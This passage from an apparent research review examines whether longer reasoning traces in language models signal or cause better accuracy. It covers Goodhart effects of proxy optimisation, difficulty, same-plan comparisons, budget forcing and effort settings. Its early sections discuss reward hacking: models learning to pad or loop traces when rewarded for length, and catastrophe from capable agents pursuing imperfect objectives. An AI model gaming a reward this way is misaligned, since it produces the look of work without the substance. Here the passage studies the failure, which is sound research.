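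Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the selection experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and chose among up to 8,192 answers. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further pressure has no information left to work with. The measured peaks followed the square root of $\log M$ closely as the data grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The bare formula raises the ceiling by only about 40% for that 500-fold increase. Token count is worse placed than a reward model in this respect. A developer can collect more comparisons to improve a reward model, but a token count is already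 exact, and no amount of data will make it more informative about quality.

### Mild failures and severe ones

A proxy can lose its correlation with the goal and still be worth pursuing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the example before training, the correlation between length and useful tokens is 0.95 across all traces but only 0.68 among the longest 1%, because those traces differ little in length. Yet they have on average about 760 more useful tokens than a typical trace. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum no matter how far one optimises the proxy, and in the strong form, optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

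The severity of the failure depends largely on how often the proxy is wildly wrong, which is described by the tails of its error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of the goal and has light tails, as a normal distribution does, selecting ever higher proxy values raises the goal without limit. If the error has heavy tails and the goal doesn't, the gain shrinks to nothing, because an extreme score is then almost always the result of one huge error. They also studied training with a penalty on KL divergence, which developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original and doing no better on the goal.

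For traces, the obvious wild error is a loop. Suppose that 1% of traces repeat themselves until they hit the token limit and contain an average amount of useful working, while the rest follow the example before training. If we always pick the longest trace, the average gain in useful tokens is as follows:

| Traces to choose from | Chance that the longest is a loop | Gain without loops | Gain with loops |
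|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 293 | 281 |
| 16 | 15% | 503 | 428 |
| 100 | 63% | 714 | 261 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 922 | 0 |

The last column rises and falls much as the gold score did. Loops in 1% of traces would hardly show in a small sample, but they determine the outcome under heavy selection. A token limit rules out a heavy tail in the strict sense, but length can still have the same effect here as a heavy-tailed variable if the limit is far above the usual length. For errors that follow a power law, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests a rough safety rule that it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. This fraction is 14% for a correlation of 0.99 and 33% for the example's 0.95.

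Heavy-tailed errors don't explain every failure. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of quality, the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments should have kept rising, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors were related to quality, since answers that a proxy overrates may have features that people dislike. They also show that an error that averages zero at every level of quality can still ruin a proxy if it occurs only at middling quality. If a model padded only its mediocre traces, length would have this flaw, and the very longest traces would all be mediocre.

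Optimising an imperfect measure a little is often safer than optimising it hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective produces a catastrophe, while the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable results. The paper's setting is far removed from token counts, but the loop table shows the same pattern, since choosing among 16 traces gains 428 useful tokens and choosing among 1,000 gains none.

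### When length could survive pressure

A proxy need not fail when it is optimised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so a proxy needs testing under the pressure it will face. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes a student with a fixed budget of effort and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both scores, while cheating raises only the test score and looking up answers raises only the homework score. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can encourage studying unless the student could score better by moving that effort into other actions. If any reasonable scoring rule can encourage studying, a weighted sum of the two scores can too.

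If length is the only score, padding is an easy alternative to reasoning. Scoring correctness as well helps, because reasoning can raise both scores and padding raises only the length score. Whether padding still raises the total depends on the penalty per token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each token earns a bonus $\lambda$ and incurs a penalty $k$, and one more useful token raises the chance of a correct answer by $q$. Another padding token raises the expected score if $\lambda > k$, and another useful token raises it if $\lambda + q > k$. So $k$ must lie between $\lambda$ and $\lambda + q$ for the score to reward useful tokens but not padding.

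Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't penalise the model for using more tokens, so any length bonus also rewards padding. Under a tight token limit, each padding token takes the place of a useful one, and the useful token earns more reward whenever $q$ is positive. In practice, training may still find padding first if it is easier to learn. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which models repeated promotion and demotion, similarly finds that when gaming the criteria takes very little effort, even the best-designed scheme can't sustain real improvement.

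A developer could also make correctness dominate the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the length bonus is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. Padding a trace from 2,000 tokens to 10,000 then adds 0.08, as much as an accuracy gain of 8 percentage points. This reward gives little incentive to sacrifice accuracy for length but still encourages padding, so length could stop measuring quality even if quality holds up.

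Even when correctness dominates the reward, it can have no influence on the training update. Under DeepSeek's group scoring, if all 16 solutions to a question are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards turns even a tiny length bonus into full-sized advantages.

Finding out whether any of these conditions holds for a real model requires experiments that apply the relevant pressure. Comparing several of one model's answers to the same question (a within-question comparison) removes difficulty as a shared cause of length and quality, but it still only selects among existing traces. Making a trained model write more or less tests whether length itself contributes to quality. If a model's naturally longer answers to a question are better but forcing extra length doesn't help, something else was causing both the length and the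 quality.

Neither design can show what a model would learn to do if it were trained to optimise length. For that, researchers need training runs that differ only in the strength of the length term, with accuracy recorded at each strength. They also need a separate test for padding, such as deleting passages and letting the model finish many times from what remains. If length still tracks quality under optimisation, accuracy should rise with length, and deleting passages should lower it. Accuracy that levels off while traces keep growing would point to padding, as would the cyclic repetition that *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports in the later stages of training with a reward for length.

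## Length and accuracy when nothing pushes on length

The simplest way to study length is to let a model answer without asking for long or short traces or selecting answers by length, and then compare the lengths of its right and wrong answers. In most such studies, the wrong answers are longer. The meaning of this result depends on which of three comparisons the researchers made, and these can give conflicting results even for the same model.

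A comparison between questions tests whether a model tends to be wrong on the questions where it writes more. A within-question comparison uses many answers to one question. A comparison between models tests whether models that write more get more questions right.

Suppose a model writes either 1,000 or 1,500 tokens on an easy question, and gets 88% right with the shorter traces and 92% with the longer ones. On a hard question it writes either 5,000 or 7,500 tokens, and gets 38% and 42% right. Longer traces are more accurate within each question, but when all the answers are pooled, longer traces are far less accurate. A second model might write twice as much on both questions and be no more accurate than the first.

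### Between questions, longer traces are more often wrong

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers to each of about 15,000 questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used two models with 1.5 billion parameters: R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces, and DeepScaleR, which another team developed from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 2,460 tokens when right and 6,106 when wrong, while R1-Distill averaged 2,907 and 6,521. The correlation between length and accuracy on MATH was about −0.7 for both models. On the easier GSM8K questions, it was −0.53 for DeepScaleR and −0.16 for R1-Distill.

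The limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer probably widened the gap on MATH. A trace that reaches the limit is long, and it is usually marked wrong because it has no final answer. Wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit.

The pattern extends beyond these two models. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, pooled results from three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on which of four benchmarks was used. The lengths of right and wrong traces still overlapped heavily, so length is a poor predictor of whether any single answer is wrong.

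Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, show how the relation between length and accuracy varies across the full range of lengths. They gave four models 150 problems from MATH-500, a standard selection from MATH, and sampled three answers per problem from each model. They sorted each model's 450 answers by length into ten groups of 45. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group.

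| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| 6 | 84.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| 7 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 9 | 62.2 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
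| 10 (longest) | 44.4 | 24.4 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks in the third and fourth groups and then falls by half, and R1-Distill-7B's falls even further. Zhai and colleagues interpret unusually long traces from these two models as a sign of struggling. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy averages 97% in the two shortest groups and only 74% in groups 4 to 9, although Zhai and colleagues describe its curve as essentially flat and suggest that it writes long traces out of habit. Its accuracy recovers in the last group, which has seven more right answers than the group before, but this could be chance.

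Each group mixes easy and hard problems, so accuracy may fall with length only because the longer groups contain more hard problems. The exact figures may also be unreliable. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, which would exceed the study's stated limit of 8,192 tokens. The paper's total of correct answers for Qwen3 implies 70% accuracy, but the ten groups average 81%.

Length can predict correctness quite well when the questions vary enough. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures this by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length scored between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500 across eight models, and reached 0.965 on problems from the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME. This predictive power is not specific to reasoning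 models. Models with reasoning training averaged 0.872 on MATH-500, models without it averaged 0.878, and the highest score came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training. The predictor also transferred badly, with AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220 when the researchers fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to another.

### Length as a sign of difficulty

If models write more because a question is harder, length is evidence of the question's difficulty, even though it correlates with wrong answers. Testing this explanation requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether the long answers were wrong.

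Su and colleagues compared two models, DeepScaleR and R1-Distill. On MATH questions that both models got right ten times out of ten, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens. On questions that only DeepScaleR always got right, it averaged 2,833. It made no errors in either set, so errors can't explain the extra length. The second set was presumably harder, since R1-Distill got each of those questions wrong at least once. R1-Distill showed the same pattern on MATH, averaging 2,323 tokens on the questions both models always got right and 3,126 on those that only it always got right. On GSM8K, R1-Distill's difference was too small to be significant.

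The relation did not hold for the hardest questions. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that neither it nor R1-Distill ever solved, and 6,646 on those that it sometimes solved but R1-Distill never did. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, average length rose and then fell as questions got easier, so the hardest questions got shorter traces than slightly easier ones. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, and call writing more than an easy question needs overthinking. But "underthinking" is the right word only if a longer trace would have helped, and a model that lacks the necessary knowledge might be right to stop early.

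*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports the link between length and difficulty, and avoids the problem of the token limit by excluding unfinished traces. It divided the questions into three equal groups by the model's success rate and found that models used more tokens on the harder questions, even though among several answers to the same question, the shorter ones tended to be better.

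Human response times offer a measure of difficulty that is independent of the models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the time people took on each item of a multiple-choice test with the number of reasoning tokens models used. Abductive reasoning means finding the most plausible explanation for something. Longer items take longer to read, and item length alone had a correlation of 0.669 with response time, so the researchers removed its effect from both measures. Response time and token count were still related, and the relation was highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The relation didn't depend much on whether the researchers included wrong answers.

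The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports a similar test with 50 items made of invented words. Items that took people longer also drew more tokens from OpenAI's o4-mini, but the overall results didn't support a general correspondence. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation dilemmas, notes that even a good correlation doesn't show that people and models reason the same way. Psychologists and AI researchers have argued over this in print, and one contribution is titled "Reasoning traces need not be faithful to account for the cost of human thinking".

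A token count could rank questions by difficulty without describing how the model solves them. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not change how closely their token counts matched human effort. If this holds for other models, comparing token counts between questions is informative, but the absolute count mostly reflects the budget setting.

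Artificial puzzles allow a more exact test, because their difficulty can be calculated. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) measures the difficulty of mazes by the number of operations that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, needs to find the best path. On mazes unlike those in training, the correlation between this number and the length of the model's trace was 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds some agreement between length and difficulty on puzzles close to the training data, and none on puzzles with a different structure. It suggests that models may partly be recalling the length of traces for similar problems. These are narrow models, and a large one has seen a much wider range of problems. But a model that had learned to associate a length with each type of problem would appear to be adjusting to difficulty on any familiar benchmark.

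Length also hardly reflects some kinds of difficulty. *Critical Thinking* varied a task in which the model follows a machine through a series of states. The trace length that gave the best accuracy rose strongly with the number of steps the machine took, but barely with the number of states it could be in. This fits the expressivity theorems, in which tokens are most useful for carrying out steps that depend on earlier ones.

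### Several answers to the same question

Length varies a lot even when the same model answers the same question. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME problems six times to each of three commercial models. On average, the longest of the six traces was 2.6 times as long as the shortest. GPT-5 Mini was the least stable and produced the 9.7-fold variation mentioned earlier. GPT-5.2 never varied by more than a factor of 2.9, and Gemini 3 Flash never varied by more than 2.0. The standard deviation of trace length for a question averaged 29% of the mean length for that question, so a model that usually writes 10,000 tokens on a problem will often write 7,000 or 13,000. The length of a single trace is therefore weak evidence of how difficult a question is.

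The experiment concerned cost, so it doesn't show whether the longer runs were better. To test that, Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest, then calculated the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second-shortest, and so on. Every question appears once at each rank, so the ranks are equally difficult.

R1-Distill was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy declined beyond these lengths. In three of the four combinations, accuracy rose and then fell, as Wu and colleagues' theory predicts, but it peaked so early that it fell over most of the range.

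Su and colleagues also report that the shortest answer was right for more than 60% of questions, and for more than 80% with DeepScaleR. These rates partly reflect how easy the questions were, rather than any benefit of brevity. DeepScaleR got all ten answers right on 64% of the GSM8K questions and 71% of the MATH questions, so any rule for choosing an answer would have worked on those.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, drew many more samples, 128 per problem. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on AMC problems, and DeepScaleR on the 2025 AIME. Accuracy fell as length increased, both across each benchmark and within single problems of different difficulty. The within-problem results matter most, because differences in difficulty between problems can't explain them.

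The main weakness of this evidence is the narrow range of models. Two of the three models in these within-question studies are closely related, all three are small, and none is recent. Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that an unusually long trace means different things in different models.

### Between models, length is mostly a matter of habit

Differences in token use between models persist over thousands of questions. On Chen and colleagues' full set of 11,872 queries, Claude Opus 4.6 used 24.2 million reasoning tokens (about 2,000 per query) and Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million (about 17,500 per query). In *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, Nous Research reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models on similar tasks, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. Nous Research thinks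 the main reason is that commercial developers trained their models to save tokens.

These differences in length are a poor guide to accuracy. Averaged over the ten groups in the table, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,100 words per answer and got 80% right. R1-Distill-7B wrote about 1,600 and got 71%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote about 2,900 and got 81%, or less if the paper's other total is correct. The models also differ in size and training, so even a clear trend across them wouldn't isolate the effect of length. The earlier test of Qwen-4B avoids those differences by comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off, and the model did much better in the mode where it wrote more.

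### Does extra length cause errors?

Among answers to the same question, longer ones could be less accurate for two reasons. The extra tokens may do harm, for example by giving the model more chances to make a mistake or abandon a correct result. Or the model may have started badly and kept writing because it was stuck, so the length would result from the bad start rather than cause the error. Cutting traces short should raise accuracy in the first case but not in the second, because the model would still be on the wrong path when it was cut off.

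Wang and colleagues argue that wrong traces are longer because the model starts badly and then tries to repair the bad start. They kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each wrong trace, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when it started the problem afresh. For most wrong traces, continuing from the first 20% lowered accuracy significantly, and continuing from longer portions lowered it more. They then trained models to abandon unpromising attempts and start again. In these models, the difference in length between right and wrong traces mostly disappeared, which is what we would expect if their explanation is right.

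Their own examples are less clear. One problem asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The short answer gives 8, because such a square must be 25 times another square, 2023 / 25 = 80.92, and only the numbers from 1 to 8 have squares below this. The long answer reaches 8 by the same route, then checks it by listing squares one after another up to 45² = 2025. The check leaves out divisibility by 5, and the final answer is 44.

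In the second example, an AIME problem about a line touching a circle, the long trace derives the same correct equation as the short one. It then switches to another method, misreads the coordinates of two points, and gets the wrong answer. In both examples, the model had the right intermediate result and lost it in later, unnecessary work. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they fit the explanation that extra tokens do harm at least as well as the explanation that long traces start badly.

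### Comparing long and short answers with the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove the effect of struggle by holding both the question and the method fixed. They sampled many answers to each question from 25 models and picked pairs that followed the same reasoning plan but in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The two pencil traces would qualify, since both multiply and then subtract. Nobody had lengthened or shortened the models' answers.

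Wang and Reid used a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters to judge whether two answers shared a plan, with the numbers blanked out so that it would focus on the method. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both answers performed the same arithmetic operations in the same order of dependence. On MATH-500, where the working is often symbolic, they relied on the model alone. They later had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, rejudge the most important pairs, those in which one answer was right and the other wrong.

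The table gives the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Models | Qwen judge | Claude Opus judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

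For most reasoning models, using at least 50% more tokens made almost no difference to accuracy. Before pairing, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. Wang and Reid conclude that longer answers appeared less accurate because harder attempts were longer, and that this effect disappears once the plan is fixed.

The figures of −0.252 and about zero can't show how much of the relation went away, because the first is a correlation and the second is a difference in accuracy. The pairs also share both a question and a plan, so part of the original correlation may have come from hard questions. Separating the two effects would require the same calculation for pairs that share a question but not a plan.

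Length also partly determines the plan. A model that keeps writing may change its method and go wrong, as in the two examples from Wang and colleagues. A judge would probably decide that the trace that listed every square followed a different plan from the short one, and discard the pair. Comparing only traces that share a plan could therefore miss some of the harm that extra tokens do. The comparison does show that saying the same thing at greater length has almost no effect on accuracy.

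Length helped in two cases. The first was the R1-Distill family, which gained on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, with the 8-billion-parameter version gaining 4.6 points on GSM8K. Models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, showed no gain, so Wang and Reid treat the effect as a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released weights. The second case was models without reasoning training on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points and a very small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off gained 4.6.

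The R1-Distill result helps interpret the earlier studies because Su and colleagues used a model from that family. That model's longer answers were mostly worse when the plans could differ, but the family's longer answers were slightly better when they followed the same plan. This makes it hard to attribute the decline to the number of tokens alone.

### What the extra tokens contained

To find out where the gains came from, Wang and Reid had an AI model label what each longer answer contained beyond its shorter partner, without knowing which of the two was right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer answer was right than when it was wrong, in any model family. Checking was more common when the longer answer was right, both for R1-Distill and for the independently trained models. For R1-Distill, substituting a result back into the problem to test it was also more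 common. A second AI labeller and two analyses that only counted words supported these findings. In the long pencil trace, the second multiplication is an example of useful added content, while "let me restate that" is an example of restatement.

This is still a correlation. A model may be more likely to check its work when it has a result worth checking, so the finding doesn't prove that adding checks to a wrong answer would have corrected it.

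Wang and Reid therefore also ran an experiment that controlled the text. They took traces from four models on eight benchmarks and had a language model write a concise and a wordy version of each, keeping the operations the same. They blanked out the numbers, gave the model being tested the question and one version, and made it answer at once. The wordy version typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The effect was positive in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but in five of those 25, only one of two methods for checking the rewrites gave a positive result.

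Some individual effects were much larger, in both directions. The wordy version raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that involves joining letters and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6 points on one that involves tracking coin flips.

Part of the typical gain may come from blanking out the numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The concise trace is three bare calculations, so removing the numbers leaves only the signs, while the wordy trace still mentions buying, giving away and doubling. When Wang and Reid removed the numbers even more thoroughly, the wordy version's advantage grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size on four arithmetic benchmarks. They regard this as a stress test, because such text is far from anything the models normally process.

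A separate experiment on GSM8K tested the effect of length without content. It had Qwen3-32B rewrite model solutions at several lengths, then padded the shortest version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Real explanations of about the same length as the padded text gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than padding did. Wang and Reid say that filler recovers none of the benefit. This is true of five models, but Mistral-7B gained a statistically significant 4.9 points from filler, though it gained far more from real explanations. Most of the benefit of a trace came from its first few words of content. Going from no working to about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points, and compressing the models' own traces from about 300 words to 27 did not detectably reduce accuracy.

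These tests don't conflict with the earlier finding that a row of dots can help a transformer, because Pfau and colleagues had trained their models to use the dots.

### How far to trust the judges

Much of this evidence depends on AI judges, whose errors may be as large as the effects. On 5,562 rewritten GSM8K traces, the Qwen judge agreed with a Claude model 88.3% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement score was 0.586, where 1 is perfect. Wang and Reid consider this too low to treat either judge as correct. Using a different judge in the same-plan study changed the result for models without reasoning training from +0.4 to −2.4 points.

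Length itself can also bias judges. In the rewriting experiment, the Qwen judge accepted wordy versions as equivalent more readily than concise ones. The other judge, a statistical classifier for arithmetic problems, favoured concise versions, accepting 28.8% of them and 12.9% of the wordy ones on one set of GSM8K rewrites. Its estimates of the benefit of wordiness were three to four times as large as the Qwen judge's. When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that both judges accepted, the effects shrank by about half. Their most robust finding is the near-zero result for independently trained reasoning models, because it was almost the same under both judges.

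## Experiments that make a finished model think longer or shorter

When a model writes freely, whatever made a trace long may also have made it wrong. To get around this, researchers make the model's traces longer or shorter without changing its weights, then compare accuracy on the same questions. Some of these experiments show clear gains in accuracy from longer traces, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers changed the length.

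### Methods and their side effects

The simplest method is to ask for more or less reasoning in the prompt, but models don't reliably comply. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) told a model how many steps to take, at about 100 tokens per step. When asked for more steps, the model wrote shorter ones, so the total hardly changed. Giving it a token limit also failed, because it couldn't count its own tokens. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found that models not trained on token limits largely ignored them.

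Effort settings and token budgets usually have more effect, but a setting can change more than the length of the trace. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's Ultra setting uses about the same effort level as Max and speeds up the work with four subagents. A token budget usually sets only a maximum, so the length below that limit still depends on the model.

Researchers can also interfere with the trace directly, using the special marker that a reasoning model writes between its reasoning and its answer. Inserting the marker early produces a forced answer. Replacing it with a word such as "Wait" whenever the model writes it makes the model keep reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues call both techniques budget forcing. A forced answer may be wrong only because the model hadn't reached the result yet. Besides prolonging the reasoning, "Wait" hints that something is wrong with the answer so far.

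### What "Wait" added to s1

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to make accuracy rise with reasoning length, as OpenAI had reported for o1. They made s1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 hard questions with traces from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. In one example, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. The researchers add "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

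Budget forcing raised s1-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. The test has 30 problems, so the model solved 17 instead of 15, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. When the researchers repeatedly stopped the model from finishing, the AIME gains levelled off after the sixth time, and doing this too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

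The published graphs for s1-32B rise much more steeply than these figures suggest, because they also include traces that the researchers cut short. Wu (2025), an independent researcher, tested shortening and lengthening separately in a reply, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*. Cutting traces short produced a rising curve in all four models, including two Qwen chat models with no training on long traces. The Qwen models started to lose correct answers when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed, while s1-32B could still answer correctly with a third of its output.

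Wu argues that such a curve shows a model recovering its normal performance as the limit is relaxed. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved on its earlier performance as its traces grew during training.

Adding "Wait" did much less. In repeated runs on the AIME, Wu found that R1-Distill-32B stayed at 77.8% after one "Wait" and after two. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 15.6% to 18.9%, the largest gain among the four models in these runs. Most answers didn't change, and DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time after the second "Wait". Answers that did change could change back. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model was wrong at first, correct after one "Wait", and wrong again after the next, so someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell when to stop adding the word.

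Zavidnyi and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model, after training it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. They made it continue up to four times, which added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens. When the model had plenty of room to finish, this didn't change its accuracy on AIME problems, but raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on a programming test. Before that training, a higher token limit had helped the model greatly on AIME problems. Its ability to use extra tokens therefore depended on the training, and forcing the trained model to write more didn't restore that ability.

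### Running out of room before the answer

The table shows how a length curve can arise. It gives the original Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME problems at each token limit and the share of traces that hit the limit before finishing.

| Token limit | Unfinished traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% |

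The two columns come from slightly different sets of runs, but they match closely. At 16,000 tokens, about a third of the traces had finished and about a third of the answers were right. At 32,000 tokens, both figures were about two thirds. Up to that point, the rise in accuracy came almost entirely from more traces reaching an answer.

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether the model could have answered correctly long before it finished reasoning. They took the traces that hit the token limit and forced an answer from each. At 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond, where 96% of traces had been unfinished. Most of the apparent benefit of a higher limit on those questions therefore came from letting the model state an answer. On AIME problems, forcing an answer at 4,000 tokens added only 8.9 points, leaving accuracy far below the 78.8% the model reached with 64,000.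 The model did need long traces for competition mathematics, which is the strongest evidence among these experiments that length helps.

### What effort settings buy

Users rarely cut traces or insert words, but they do choose effort settings. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) measured how much these settings add to accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions in science, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. It tested each model with reasoning set to off and with budgets of 1,024 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. It also checked the logs, because a model can reason even when reasoning is set to off. GPT-5 still did so on 18.2% of questions, so its first figure below overstates its accuracy without reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

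| Model | Reasoning off | 1,024-token budget | 8,192-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 73.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.4 scored 12.74 points higher with the larger reasoning budget than with no reasoning, and nearly all of this gain came with the smaller budget. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.10 points from the same change. With the smaller budget, it used an average of 406 tokens per question and scored no higher than with no reasoning. Across four models, including these two and Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the budget eightfold from the smaller to the larger added between 0.48 and 2.10 points and used 342 to 788 more tokens per question.

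GPT-5.4 used about 590 reasoning tokens per question on the larger budget, or 46 for each point it gained over no reasoning. Compared with the smaller budget, it used at least 600 extra tokens per extra point.

With the eightfold larger budget, the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed. Their traces were therefore not necessarily eight times longer, and raising the limit further would have had little effect on most questions. The averages could also hide larger gains on hard problems, because only one of the ten sets consists of AIME problems and it has just 30 questions. The Qwen3.5-4B figures are more relevant to someone choosing a setting for competition mathematics.

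Preet and colleagues also tested five prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. In eight models with reasoning off, the prompts raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points, with no clear difference between them. In four models that reasoned by default, none of the five helped. Asking for reasoning seems to help mainly when the model wouldn't otherwise reason.

### When accuracy rises and then falls

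Making a model reason far beyond its usual length can make it much less accurate. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to traces from three small R1-Distill models. In one test on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens, about 40 times the normal length. All nine combinations of model and benchmark showed the same pattern.

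Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are an illusion. In their view, "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and more varied answers sometimes happen to include the right one. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve and a reward that follows another bell curve around the ideal answer. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres and $s$ is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

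$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\; e^{-d^2/2s}$$

The expected reward is highest when $s = d^2$. Suppose the centres are 3 apart and the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1. If the answers also have a standard deviation of 1, the expected reward is 0.030. It rises to 0.081 when their standard deviation is about 2.8, because more answers land near the ideal one. It falls to 0.038 at a standard deviation of 10, because the answers are spread too widely. The model's typical answer is no better in any of these cases. If the centres coincide, more variety lowers the expected reward.

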